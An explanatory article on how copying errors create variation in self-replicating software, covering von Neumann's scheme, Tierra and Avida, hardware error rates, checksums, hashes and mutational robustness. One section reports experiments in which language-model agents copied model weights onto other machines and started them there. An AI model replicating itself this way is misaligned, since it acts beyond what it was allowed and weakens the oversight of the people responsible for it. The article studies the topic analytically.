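# Copying errors in self-replicating software and their role in evolution

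## Replication, mutation and selection in software

Self-replicating software makes copies of itself or gets another program to make them. Computer viruses and worms are familiar examples. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also written small self-copying programs, usually called digital organisms, to study evolution, and in the last few years several groups have shown that language models can copy themselves too. All of these programs multiply, but whether they also evolve depends largely on copying errors. Selection soon runs out of differences to act on if every copy is exact, but if errors are too frequent, the population loses its working programs.

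The vocabulary comes from evolutionary biology and carries over with little change. A *replicator* is anything that causes copies of itself to come into being, here a program, a model or a text. Its *genome* is the information it passes on: program code for a digital organism, a file of numbers for a neural network, in some cases just a page or two of text. A *mutation* is a change in the genome that the offspring inherits, whatever caused it. A *copying error*, meaning an unintended difference between a copy and its original, is one cause of mutations among several. (Someone who edits a virus by hand and releases the new version has produced a mutation without any copying error.)

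*Heritable variation* means differences between replicators that their offspring also show. If a program runs slowly because its computer is overloaded, its offspring on another computer will run at normal speed, so the slowness is not heritable.

*Fitness* is the expected number of viable offspring a replicator leaves, where *viable* means able to replicate in turn. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) defines it almost identically, because offspring that cannot reproduce contribute nothing to adaptation. So a program that writes ten copies, eight of which crash on startup, has a fitness of two and loses out to a program that writes three viable copies.

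### What evolution by natural selection needs

*Selection* is a change in the make-up of a population because some variants leave more offspring than others. A small calculation gives a feel for its speed. Suppose a computer's memory holds 1,000 programs. One of them leaves three offspring, the other 999 leave two each, all offspring are exact copies that replace their parents, and after every generation a random cull brings the total back to 1,000. If p is the share of the more fertile type, its share in the next generation is on average

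p′ = 3p / (3p + 2(1 − p))

and the ratio of the fertile type to the rest grows by half each time. Starting from 1 to 999, the fertile type is in the majority by the eighteenth generation, provided it gets through the first few culls, which for a single program is partly luck.

In "The Units of Selection" (1970), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three requirements for evolution by natural selection. Individuals in a population must differ in form, physiology or behaviour. The different types must survive and reproduce at different rates. These differences in fitness must be heritable, so that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations. The requirements are often summarised as variation, differences in reproduction, and inheritance. Lewontin was asking whether genes, organisms or whole groups can evolve, and conditions general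 enough to cover all three apply to software without adjustment.

According to the International Society for Artificial Life's overview of digital evolution, little would change over time if every offspring were a perfect clone, and if everything survived and reproduced for ever, the result would be a very large population of random organisms. Without inheritance, a program that did well would leave offspring no better than any other program's, so improvements would not build up over generations.

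Self-replication is not on Lewontin's list, and many things evolve in computers without it. Hintze gives the example of bus timetables, which engineers often improve with a genetic algorithm, an outer program that copies candidate solutions, alters them at random and keeps the best. The timetables improve under selection but cannot replicate themselves. The outer program also scores each candidate and sets its number of offspring. Most digital evolution systems assign no scores, and a program's number of offspring depends on how well it copies itself, obtains memory and processor time, and avoids deletion. As a quick test to distinguish the two, the Society suggests asking whether a mutation could leave the organism unable to replicate. A mutation cannot do this to a timetable, because the outer program does the copying.

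### Von Neumann's scheme

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. Machine tools normally make things simpler than themselves. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his view that there is a minimum number of parts "below which complication is degenerative", so that each machine makes a simpler one. He thought that machines above this minimum could make others at least as complex as themselves.

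Von Neumann's design has three parts. The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from loose components. The copier, B, duplicates a description without interpreting it. The controller, C, runs the other two in the right order. A tape holds a description of all three parts, written φ(A+B+C). To reproduce, C first has B make two copies of the tape. It then has A read one copy and build a new A+B+C. Finally, it attaches the other copy to the new machine and disconnects that machine from the parent. The offspring has both the machinery and the tape, so it can reproduce in the same way.

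The constructor therefore interprets the description, and the copier copies it. If the constructor had to build the tape as well, the tape would have to describe itself, and that description would need to include a description of itself, and so on without end. Copying the tape without interpreting it avoids this regress, because the tape then has to describe only the machine. Living cells use their DNA in a very similar way, reading it to make proteins and, in a separate process, copying it for the daughter cell.

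Blind copying also settles what happens to errors, as five lines of Python can show:

```python
genome = "print('hello')"
for generation in range(4):
    exec(genome)                                 # first use: run it
    copy = "".join(symbol for symbol in genome)  # second use: copy it
    genome = copy
```

Line 1 is the description. Line 3 executes it, line 4 copies it symbol by symbol without interpreting it, and line 5 passes the copy to the next generation. If no errors occur, the program prints "hello" four times.

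An error in copying the genome passes to any descendants, while an error in running it affects only the individual in which it occurs. Suppose a memory fault garbles line 3 as the second generation runs, and the screen shows "hallo". The genome is still intact, so the third generation prints "hello" again. Suppose instead that the fault strikes line 4 and changes the "e" to an "a" in the copy. The second generation has already printed "hello", but the third and all later generations would print "hallo", because line 4 now copies the "a". If the fault had instead changed the "p" of "print" to a "q", the third generation would have crashed before copying itself.

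Copying errors in von Neumann's machine can be harmless or useful as well as fatal. Zhang and colleagues describe a version of the machine with an extra part, D, whose function is unrelated to reproduction, and a tape that describes A+B+C+D. Random damage to the description of A, B or C tends to produce sterile offspring. Damage to the description of D leaves reproduction intact, and the descendants inherit a changed function, which selection can then favour or eliminate.

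In the toy program, the loop does all the reproducing, and the genome contains no instructions for it. A *quine*, a program that prints its own source code, is closer to true self-replication. It holds a template of its own text as data, together with instructions that fill the template with itself and print the result. Zhang and colleagues match these pieces one by one with von Neumann's tape, constructor, copier and controller.

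Even a quine needs an interpreter to run it, and people disagree about how much outside help a self-replicator may have. On Zhang and colleagues' strict reading, copying a file falls short of self-reproduction because it needs an operating system with a copy command. Hintze answers that no known organism would meet that standard either. Viruses rely on their host's entire metabolism, and humans need a mate and a supply of essential amino acids. Hintze's looser usage seems better for questions about evolution, because Lewontin's conditions don't restrict where the machinery comes from. They require only that differences in the genome affect the number of offspring, and that the offspring inherit those differences.

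### Digital organisms: Tierra and Avida

The best-known early system of digital organisms is Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Tierra is a simulated computer with its own machine language of 32 instructions, and the organisms are programs in that language. The simulation is partly a safety measure. Ray points out in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that the programs are only data on the real computer running the simulation, no more dangerous than the text in a word processor.

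Ray wrote one ancestor by hand, an 80-instruction program that does nothing except copy itself. Short patterns of do-nothing instructions mark its two ends. To reproduce, it searches memory for those patterns, subtracts one address from the other to get its own length, requests a free block of memory of that size, and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. The DIVIDE instruction then gives the new program its own processor, and the parent starts on the next copy. The first replication takes 839 steps and each later one takes 813. The program has no separate tape holding its description, because the copy loop copies the same instructions that the processor executes.

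The memory, which Ray named the soup, has room for about 60,000 instructions. When it is 80% full, with about 375 programs in it, a routine named the reaper begins deleting programs. It is more likely to delete older programs and those whose instructions keep producing error conditions. Programs thus compete for memory and processor time, and a variant that copies itself in fewer steps, or fits into less space, can leave more offspring without anyone selecting it.

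What Tierra would lack, if it behaved like an ordinary computer, is variation. Ray remarks that without mutations at the outset of a run there would be no evolution. He therefore built them in, from two sources:

- *Background mutation.* The system picks bits at random from the whole soup and flips them, about one for every 10,000 instructions it executes. Ray compares this to cosmic rays. It can strike a program at any time, whether or not the program is copying itself.
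- *Copy mutation.* While a program copies instructions into its offspring, the system flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. For the 80-instruction ancestor this works out at an error in roughly 3 to 8 of every 100 copies.

Only the second source produces copying errors in the strict sense, because a background flip alters the parent, which then copies its altered genome correctly. The offspring inherit the change in both cases.

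Ray lists another imperfection separately from these two, which is that Tierra's instructions sometimes misfire. The instruction that adds one to a number, for example, occasionally adds two or nothing. As in the toy program, an error of this kind disappears with the individual in which it happened, unless it changes the genome that the offspring receive. It can do that in Tierra because a program copies itself by executing its own instructions. If the faulty addition is the one that moves the copy loop forward to the next instruction, the loop can skip an instruction or put it in the wrong place, and the offspring then get a damaged genome. Similarly, a badly built copier in von Neumann's machine would make badly copied tapes.

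Avida, a later platform, adopted much of this design, and a good deal of the experimental work on error rates uses it. Each Avida program has a genome of computer instructions, including those that copy the genome, line by line, into another memory space. Programs can earn extra processor time by carrying out simple logical operations on numbers, so selection can favour abilities other than fast copying. Here too, the experimenter sets the probability that the copy instruction writes a random instruction instead of the correct one, and can also set probabilities for inserting or deleting an instruction when a program divides. Researchers can therefore run the same ancestor many times at different error rates and compare the outcomes, which is very hard to do with living organisms.

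### Viruses, worms and language models

Outside the simulators, software replicates on ordinary machines, which aren't set up to introduce copying errors. A computer virus inserts copies of its code into other programs, and a worm sends complete copies of itself across a network. Ray described both as capable of self-replication "but fortunately, not evolution". He also thought that real machine languages might not support much evolution even if errors did occur, because almost any random change to the code would break the program. New strains of virus have come mainly from programmers.

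Language models are the newest kind of self-replicating software. A language model is a neural network that continues a text, and its *weights*, the learned numbers inside the network, determine how it behaves. The model itself only produces text, but an AI agent combines it with software that carries out the commands it writes. An agent with access to the right files can copy its own weights to another machine and start them there, in which case the weights are its genome. The Alignment Forum post *personality self replicators* describes agents, such as those of the OpenClaw framework, whose identity lies in a small set of text files and which rely on a language model for their thinking. These agents can replicate by copying only the text files, but they then depend more heavily on outside resources. Hintze built small models that write a program to train their offspring, so the program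 is the genome and the weights form anew in every generation.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research paper, reports that the freely downloadable model Qwen3.6-27B set up a working copy of itself on another machine in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 managed 81%, but it was installing a Qwen model's weights because it had no access to its own. The targets were purpose-built test machines without the defences of real ones, and the agents knew their addresses in advance. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic announced on 12 October 2026 that models under 30 billion parameters (weights) could handle steps of the process but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Anthropic said that GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, and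 stronger models did complete it in simplified tests with some security steps removed.

The copies in the Palisade experiments differed in small ways, such as folder paths, start-up scripts and configuration files. But the agents worked these out during each installation, and there is little reason to expect a replica to pass them on to its own copies. The weights are copied as a file, and an ordinary file copy is exact. Of Lewontin's three conditions, then, inheritance is fully present and variation is missing, which is why Hintze concludes that a model replicating this way does not evolve.

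## Where copying errors come from and how far they can be reduced

When a working computer copies a file, the copy almost always matches the original bit for bit, and most software depends on that. Nellis and Stepney call this *crisp* copying in *Embodied copying for richer evolution*. A programmer who writes `a := b` expects `a` to hold exactly what `b` holds. Researchers who want mutations in a simulator have to add them on purpose, as Ray did in Tierra.

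Nellis and Stepney break the copying of a string into four operations: finding the start, checking for the end, copying one character and moving on to the next. A fault in copying a character writes the wrong one. If the check for the end succeeds too early, the copy is too short, and a fault in moving to the next character can skip or repeat one. The copy is exact if all four operations work, so the error rate of software on ordinary machines depends on how often the hardware fails at one of them.

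### From one disk to another

When an agent copies its weights to a computer in another building, bits can change at any stage of the transfer. The first computer reads the file from its disk into memory, and a processor then passes it to the network, often compressing or encrypting it first. Cables and switches carry it to the second computer, which goes through similar steps in reverse.

Disks sometimes return data that differ from what the computer wrote. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) summarises a six-month study from 2007 at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN wrote about 97 petabytes (97 million gigabytes) across 3,000 machines and found 128 megabytes of permanently corrupted data, or about one byte in 800 million. The study detected 500 errors on 100 of the machines. The same paper cites a 2008 study by the storage company NetApp, in which cheaper,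 high-capacity disks corrupted data at ten times the rate of more expensive ones.

Errors can also occur at the next stage, in memory. Schroeder and Pinheiro (2009), in *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, tracked memory errors in a large fleet of ordinary servers for two and a half years, because most earlier work had tested memory chips in laboratories. About 8% of the memory modules had at least one error each year, according to lecture slides by the computer scientist Thomas Herault. Most of these errors do no harm, since servers normally use error-correcting memory, which stores a few extra bits with each piece of data and uses them to repair a flipped bit. Many personal computers lack this protection. Herault's slides also describe a supercomputer that ran with error correction switched off and had thousands of memory faults while it was being studied, many with two bits flipped at once.

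Processors can also make errors. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues reported in *Cores that don't count* (2021) that a few processor cores per several thousand machines at Google occasionally compute a wrong answer without any sign of it. They called these cores "mercurial", and engineers now call the result *silent data corruption*. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, much higher than the rate of errors from cosmic rays. A University of Athens study, reported in Infobae's *Los fallos "silenciosos" de los chips ponen a prueba a los fabricantes* (2026), gives the same figure for processors at Meta, Google and Alibaba. Chip makers catch 95 to 99% of the defects before sale, but according to the study, catching them all is unfeasible with current manufacturing methods.

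A defective chip can be right nearly all the time, so the figure of one device in a thousand doesn't give the error rate per bit. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a test at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. They ran the same small training job 50 times on a graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic for language models) that they already knew was faulty, and only one run gave a different result. Their detection system monitored ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents of silent corruption, on 13 faulty GPUs. That is about one incident per 220 years of work by a single GPU, or one roughly every eight days in a cluster of 10,000.

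Testing chips before deployment catches only some of the defective ones. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. When they repeated the exact computation that had first exposed each defect, some chips failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. Only a quarter of the cases showed up in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year of use, which suggests wear. Zheng and colleagues say that synthetic tests miss more than 60% of defective devices, while Lei and colleagues cite a detection rate of about 70% for the manufacturer's diagnostic suite. The two figures probably refer to different tests, but both imply that many defective chips stay in service.

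Training a model takes far more arithmetic than copying one, so these GPU figures surely overstate the risk of error in a plain file copy. They are more relevant to a replicator that keeps training its weights before passing them on.

In *The TCP and UDP checksum algorithm may soon need updating*, Levine describes users who sent their data over a network as a long series of 4-gigabyte files. Nobody noticed any errors until the users began to verify each file on arrival and found that about 20% had been corrupted in transit. This is a single anecdote from a mailing list, and it may reflect one bad piece of equipment on the route.

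### The chance of an exact copy

Let *u* be the probability of an error at any one symbol, and *L* the number of symbols in the genome. The expected number of errors per copy is then

U = uL

A copy is exact only if every symbol comes out right. If errors strike each symbol independently, the probability of this is

(1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−U)

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 1 − u is close to −u when u is small. About 37% of copies are exact when the expected number of errors per copy is one, and about 5% when it is three.

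A model with 27 billion weights, the size of the Qwen model in the Palisade experiments, has a genome of 4.3 × 10¹¹ bits, or 54 gigabytes, if each weight takes up 16 bits. Real copying paths vary enormously in their error rates, but if the whole path from disk to disk had a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per bit, the expected number of errors per copy, U, would be 0.00043, and about one copy in 2,300 would contain an error. At the same rate, a text file of 5,000 characters, which might be the entire genome of an agent that rents its language model from someone else, would be copied incorrectly about once in 25 billion copies.

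| Genome | Length (L) | Error rate (u) | Errors per copy (U) | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra's ancestor, at its highest copy-mutation rate | 80 instructions | 1 in 1,000 | 0.08 | 92% |
| Text file of 5,000 characters | 40,000 bits | 10⁻¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | all but 1 in 25 billion |
| 27 billion weights | 4.3 × 10¹¹ bits | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.00043 | all but 1 in 2,300 |
| 27 billion weights, at the rate implied by Levine's anecdote | 4.3 × 10¹¹ bits | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 3 | 5% |

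If errors were spread evenly over Levine's 4-gigabyte files, as the last row assumes, a 54-gigabyte file, which is 13.5 times as long, would arrive intact only about one time in 20.

The formula can mislead badly when errors are unevenly spread, as real errors often are. At the CERN rate of one corrupted byte in 800 million, a 54-gigabyte file should contain about 65 bad bytes, and if errors were independent, an exact copy would practically never occur. But if the 500 errors account for the 128 megabytes, each destroyed about a quarter of a megabyte, and there was only one error per 194 terabytes. Only about one in 3,600 copies of a 54-gigabyte file would then be damaged. The average number of bad bytes per copy is high, even though almost all copies are perfect, because the few damaged copies each lose a large block of data.

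Processor faults also tend to change several bits together. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the logic gates of a GPU, using more than three million hours of simulator time. Most of the bit-flip errors changed more than one bit. Other faults turned a result into zero, infinity or a marker for "not a number".

Errors also cluster by machine. Lei and colleagues traced every incident they found to a permanent defect, so errors kept recurring on the same GPU. A replicator that spreads over a thousand computers might therefore make perfect copies on 999 of them and occasional bad copies on the last, so an average error rate would not describe any of the machines well.

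### Redundancy, checksums and hashes

All protection against errors relies on *redundancy*, extra symbols that add no new information but let the receiver notice or repair damage. The simplest method is to send each bit three times and take a majority vote. If each copy of a bit has probability u of arriving wrong, the vote fails when at least two of the three copies are wrong, which has probability 3u² − 2u³. If one bit in 100 arrives wrong, voting reduces the error rate to about 3 in 10,000, and sending five copies reduces it to about 1 in 100,000.

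Practical error-correcting codes need far fewer extra bits than repetition does. Error-correcting memory typically adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which is enough to repair any single flipped bit and to detect, but not repair, any two. This protection would have detected the double flips on the supercomputer if it had been turned on.

If the sender still has the original, the receiver often only needs to detect an error and ask for the data again. A *checksum*, a short number calculated from the data, helps the receiver detect errors. For example, if the letters of the alphabet are numbered from 1 to 26, the letters of "hello" add up to 52. The sender transmits the word along with the 52. If "hallo" arrives, its letters add up to 48, and the receiver asks for the word again. But "holle" also adds up to 52, so a plain sum misses letters that have changed places.

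Longer and better-designed checksums miss fewer errors. TCP, the protocol that carries most files across the internet, attaches a 16-bit checksum to each packet of data, and random damage has about a 1 in 65,536 chance of going undetected. Ethernet links add a 32-bit check called a CRC, which misses random damage about 1 time in 4 billion.

More errors can get through than these numbers suggest, because each check protects data only from the point where one device calculates the check to the point where another verifies it. *What should e2e protocols know about lower layers?* (Stone, 2001) quotes the network researcher Craig Partridge, who recalled from their measurements that some systems damaged about one packet in 100. Bad network adapters in the sending computers damaged the data after the computer had calculated the TCP checksum but before the CRC was calculated. The stronger CRC therefore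 matched the damaged packet, and only the weaker TCP checksum could reveal the damage. A 54-gigabyte file needs about 36 million packets of 1,500 bytes. If one in 100 were damaged at random, 360,000 packets would be bad, and five or six of them would get past the TCP checksum.

*How both TCP and Ethernet checksums fail* (Jones, 2015) describes a network switch at Twitter that was corrupting packets. Switches recalculate the CRC before they send a packet on, so a packet corrupted inside the switch leaves with a CRC that matches the bad data. The hypothesis was that a corrupt packet occasionally passed the TCP check as well, and that one of these ended up in a cache, a store of frequently used data. After replacing the switch, the team kept seeing errors until it cleared the cache. A bug in the operating system turned out to have contributed too.

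A *cryptographic hash* can check a whole file for copying errors with almost no chance of missing one. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and changing even one bit of the file gives an unrelated result. The sender calculates the hash from the original, and the receiver calculates it from the copy. If the two differ, the receiver discards the copy and tries again.

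A random corruption has a chance of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, of producing the same hash as the original. In the example of the 27-billion-weight model, one copy in 2,300 contains an error, so someone would have to make about 3 × 10⁸⁰ copies, roughly the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe, to expect one corrupted copy to pass the check. The check requires 32 bytes for the hash, the time to read the file through, and a repeat of one transfer in 2,300.

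### What Shannon's theorem promises

The hash works because the sender keeps a good original and can send it again. When there is no good original to resend, as when the only copy is on an ageing disk, that copy must contain enough redundancy to repair the damage. With majority voting, each reduction in errors requires more repetition, which leaves less room for the message.

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that it needn't be. According to his noisy-channel theorem, every noisy channel has a *capacity* C, the number of useful bits it can carry per bit sent. For a channel that flips each bit independently with probability u, the capacity is

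C = 1 + u log₂ u + (1 − u) log₂(1 − u)

If one bit in 100 flips, the channel capacity C is about 0.92. As long as the message takes up less than 92% of the bits sent, some codes can make the probability of error as small as anyone wants, and going from one error in a million to one in a trillion doesn't require a larger share of redundant bits. The redundant bits add about 9% to the length of the message, compared with 200% for sending everything three times.

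To make errors rare, the sender has to encode the message in long blocks, so that each check bit depends on many message bits. The probability of error then falls roughly exponentially as the blocks get longer, but longer blocks need more memory and computing time, and the receiver has to wait for a whole block before decoding it.

The theorem doesn't guarantee an error probability of zero. If two valid blocks of n bits differ in d places, noise can flip exactly those d bits, with a probability of u^d(1 − u)^(n−d), and the receiver then gets a valid block with the wrong message. Longer blocks make this rarer but never impossible. A hash has a similar limit, because there are far more possible 54-gigabyte files than 256-bit hashes, so many different files must have the same hash.

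### What a hash does not catch

A matching hash means that the copy is the same as the file the sender hashed, even if that file was already damaged. Zheng and colleagues describe ten training runs that engineers at ByteDance started from the same *checkpoint*, a saved state of a model's weights. In six of the runs, the model's error shot up at varying points, while others went smoothly. The engineers stopped training and took the affected machines out of service to look for a defective GPU. Runs like these can carry on and save corrupted checkpoints, and every later copy of such a checkpoint would pass its hash check. If the model then replicates, its descendants inherit the damage, which would be a mutation even though no copying error has taken place.

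A file can also be damaged after it passes the check. Suppose the disk corrupts part of it a month later. If the replicator then calculates a new hash from the damaged file and sends it with the next copy, the hash will match and the error will go through. A replicator that had kept its parent's hash and checked itself against it before copying would have found the error. A hash inherited unchanged from the first ancestor therefore gives far better protection than one recalculated in each generation.

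The check itself can fail. Rubrik (2026), a data-security company, found that some of its encrypted data no longer passed authentication, a test for tampering and damage. The cause was a single processor instruction that sometimes gave the wrong answer on one rented cloud machine, and the company recovered all of the data. A fault like this mostly causes good data to be rejected. In a replicator, this would mean a lost offspring, which lowers its fitness but doesn't produce a mutant. A check that accepts everything, or is never run, is more dangerous. Ordinary copy commands generally don't compare hashes afterwards, so a replicator that relies on them has only the protection built into the disks, memory and network. It is far from certain that selection would preserve a more careful routine.

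Finally, some changes are deliberate. People who run a model on a smaller computer often round its weights, for instance from 16 bits each to 4, which shrinks the 27-billion-weight model from 54 gigabytes to about 13.5. Nearly every weight changes slightly. The rounded file no longer matches the original hash, but the person doing the rounding expects this and publishes a new one. Offspring copied from the rounded file inherit the changes, so rounding is also a mutation, and a far larger one than any flipped bit. Rounding the same weights again to the same set of values changes nothing, so it isn't a steady source of variation.

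### Identical bits that behave differently

Two exact copies of a model can give different answers on different machines. Computers store fractional numbers to a limited precision and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model adds up a huge number of terms, and different chips, or even the same chips on different runs, may add them in a different order. The effect is usually tiny, but if two candidate words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the text that follows will then differ too.

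Before Zheng and colleagues could look for defective GPUs, they had to remove harmless rounding differences between machines, which could be mistaken for faults. They held the random numbers, calculation routines and order of communication constant, after which machines without faults gave results that matched bit for bit, with no measurable loss of speed.

Rounding differences between chips can change how a model behaves without changing its genome, the weights. If a model behaves oddly on one type of chip and copies its weights to another type, the offspring behaves as its parent would have on the second type. The odd behavior is an effect of the environment, like the slowness of a program on an overloaded computer. It becomes heritable only if the model continues training on the first chip and passes on the resulting weights, because the rounding differences then affect the weights themselves.

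### Is perfect copying possible?

Some people argue that perfect copying is physically impossible, so any self-replicating machine will eventually mutate and evolve. The usual reply is that error correction can make errors so rare that none will occur before the stars burn out.

Error correction cannot reduce the chance of a mutation to exactly zero, although some people defending it claim that it does. No physical channel has an error rate of exactly zero, and Shannon's theorem does not guarantee one at any finite block length. But evolution needs mutants that actually appear in a finite population, and an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰ per copy won't produce any.

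Neither argument is enough to determine how often a real replicator mutates, because the figure of 10⁻⁷⁷ applies only to copies that go through a working check. If a population makes a million copies of the 27-billion-weight model in each generation, at the illustrative error rate and with no checks, about 430 of the copies contain an error. If all but one in a thousand copies go through a hash check, a faulty copy gets through about once every two generations. This is very rare by the standards of Tierra, but about 10⁷⁴ times more frequent than it would be if every copy were checked.

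## What a copying error does to a program

The effect of a copying error depends on how the genome encodes the program and which part of the genome the error hits. If a million copies of a 27-billion-weight model include 430 faulty ones, most of those will probably work about as well as their parent. By a rough estimate, though, the error in 27 of them will turn one weight into an enormous number, and those models will most likely write gibberish. A compressed program is far more fragile, because a single wrong bit can make the whole file unreadable.

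### Lethal, harmful, neutral and beneficial mutations

A *lethal* mutation leaves a program unable to replicate. A *harmful* one lowers its fitness, a *neutral* one leaves it unchanged and a *beneficial* one raises it.

Tierra's ancestor can illustrate all four. It takes 813 steps to produce each offspring, including 80 passes through its copy loop. If an error destroys the instruction that requests memory, the program has nowhere to put its offspring, so the mutation is lethal. An extra do-nothing instruction inside the loop adds about 80 steps, so each offspring takes 10% longer. The same instruction outside the loop adds only a step or two, which is nearly neutral. If the loop contained an instruction it didn't need, an error that removed it would be beneficial.

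These labels also depend on the environment. In Avida, a mutation that stops a program from carrying out a logical operation is harmful if the experimenter rewards that operation, but may well be neutral if not.

The *neutral fraction*, v, is the share of single mutations that leave fitness unchanged. The toy genome `print('hello')` has 14 characters and relies on an outside loop to run and copy it. Suppose an error always replaces one character with a different lowercase letter, and all positions are equally at risk. An error in any of the five letters of "hello" changes only the text on the screen, while an error anywhere else crashes the program, so v is 5/14, or about 0.36.

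If the message had 19 letters instead of five, v would rise to 19/28, or 0.68. But the program would be no safer, because the nine critical characters would still be there, and each would be as likely to go wrong as before. A better measure of the damage is the expected number of non-neutral errors per copy,

U(1 − v)

which is 9u for both programs, where u is the error rate per character. And if someone compressed the program, and the decompressor rejected damaged files, v would be zero.

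### Ray's error-tolerant language

Machine code consists of numbers. Part of each number specifies an operation, and the rest often holds an *operand*, such as a quantity or a memory address. Suppose an instruction makes the processor jump to address 20, which is 10100 in binary. If the first bit flips, the address becomes 4, and the processor continues from the middle of an unrelated routine. An extra instruction near the start of a program can do more damage because it shifts everything after it by one place, so jumps to fixed addresses in the shifted code land one instruction too early.

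Ray called such languages "brittle" because almost none of the programs one could write in them would work. He changed three things to make Tierra's language less brittle.

The first was the size of the instruction set. Tierra has 32 five-bit instructions, one for each possible pattern of five bits, so flipping a bit always produces another valid instruction. Ray wanted a number close to that of the genetic code, in which 64 three-letter words of DNA stand for 20 amino acids. He warned that some instruction sets only look small. Redcode, the language of a game in which programs fight over a simulated computer's memory, has ten operations in some versions, but about 10¹¹ instructions once the operands are included.

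He therefore removed numeric operands as well. A Tierra program has to build any number it uses. To get 5, for example, it can start from 0, flip the lowest bit to get 1, shift the bits left twice to get 4, and flip the lowest bit again. An error in this sequence gives the wrong number, but the language doesn't need a separate instruction for every possible number.

Finally, Ray replaced addresses with patterns, an idea he took from how protein molecules find each other by matching shapes. Tierra has two do-nothing instructions, which can be written as 0 and 1. If a jump instruction is followed by the pattern 0001, the system searches outward in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, 1110, and the program continues from there. The jump still works if an error has moved the target by a few places. If the system finds no match, it records an error and the program continues with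 the next instruction.

Ray's case against ordinary machine code leaves out the fact that a copying error changes a small part of a program that already works. The result could therefore be much more likely to work than a program written at random, whose chance of working equals the share of all possible programs that work.

### Random replicators in Avida

In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) generated three billion random programs from Avida's 26 instructions, a billion each of lengths 8, 15 and 30. They counted a program as a self-replicator only if its offspring could replicate too, since many divided into two programs that couldn't replicate. They found 6 self-replicators of length 8, 58 of length 15 and 106 of length 30.

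About one in 17 million programs of length 15 should be able to replicate. That is a small fraction, as Ray's brittleness would suggest, but there are so many possible programs of that length that it amounts to about 10¹⁴ replicators.

Many of these replicators copied themselves inaccurately even with the mutation rate set to zero. All six of length 8 made exact copies, but none of the longer ones did. Their own instructions caused the same error every time, and the offspring were usually shorter than the parent. For example, the 15-instruction program `wtnvfgnxgbsoplp` produces the 10-instruction program `wtnvfgnxgb`, which can also replicate because the last five instructions weren't needed.

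LaBar and colleagues then evolved each replicator ten times, each time for 1,000 generations in a population of 3,600, with about one wrong instruction in every ten divisions. Most of the replicators more than doubled their fitness. About 3% did not, and the researchers call these evolutionarily sterile. They may include both programs that every mutation kills and programs that already copied themselves about as fast as possible, since either kind would be sterile.

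In a second test, the 58 replicators of length 15 could earn processor time by performing any of nine logical operations. Each evolved at least one operation in at least one of ten runs. Avida's standard ancestor, which a programmer wrote by hand, did so in only one of ten runs, so careful design evidently doesn't make a program easier to improve by mutation.

These experiments show the combined result of thousands of mutations and selection, so they don't give the fraction of mutations that are neutral. An earlier study, *Genome complexity, robustness and genetic interactions in digital organisms* by Lenski, Ofria, Collier and Adami (1999), tested mutations directly by inserting one or several into digital organisms and measuring the organisms' fitness. Single mutations did less damage on average to complex programs, which had evolved to perform mathematical operations, than to simple ones,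 which had evolved only to copy themselves quickly. Two mutations that each halve a program's fitness would together reduce it to a quarter if they didn't interact, but programs with several mutations were usually fitter than this kind of calculation predicts.

### Ordinary software

Programs that people write for everyday use are also less brittle than Ray thought, at least for some types of error. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, made random edits to 22 programs, from short sorting routines to widely used tools such as grep and bzip2. Each edit deleted a statement, copied one to another place, or swapped two. They edited both the source code and the assembly code, a readable form of machine code, and made at least 200 mutants of each program for each type of edit. A mutant counted as neutral if it still passed all of the program's tests.

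On average 36.8% of the mutants were neutral, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

An obvious objection is that the tests may have been too weak to notice the damage. Schulte and colleagues anticipated this by editing only code that the tests actually ran, and by counting mutants once if they compiled to the same machine code. They also included programs with very thorough tests:

| Programs | Share of the code that the tests run | Neutral mutants |
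|---|---|---|
| 4 sorting routines | 100% | 26.7% |
| 4 benchmark programs from software-testing research | 82–96% | 29.8% |
| 14 production programs | 38% on average | 43.7% |

The objection seems partly right. The best-tested programs had the smallest share of neutral mutants, but it was still more than a quarter. For comparison, when the only test of a sorting program was that it compiled and ran without crashing, 84.8% of mutants passed.

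The team also examined 35 neutral mutants of one sorting program by hand, and all 35 sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the blank space they printed between numbers, ten changed internal variables in ways that didn't matter, and six did redundant computation. In a self-replicating program, redundant computation would be slightly harmful, because a slower program leaves fewer offspring. A replicator's neutral fraction is therefore probably somewhat lower than in these tests.

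The share of neutral mutations also depended on the programming language. For the same sorting algorithms, an average of 39.5% of mutations to the assembly code were neutral if the program was written in C++, but only 18.6% if it was written in OCaml.

Neutral mutations can add up to large changes. Schulte and colleagues repeatedly mutated a sorting program of 175 assembly lines, discarding every mutant that failed a test, until they had mutants with 250 successive edits that still passed every test. Without this filtering, the chance that 250 random edits in a row would all be neutral is about 10⁻¹⁴⁶, if 26% of edits are neutral at each step.

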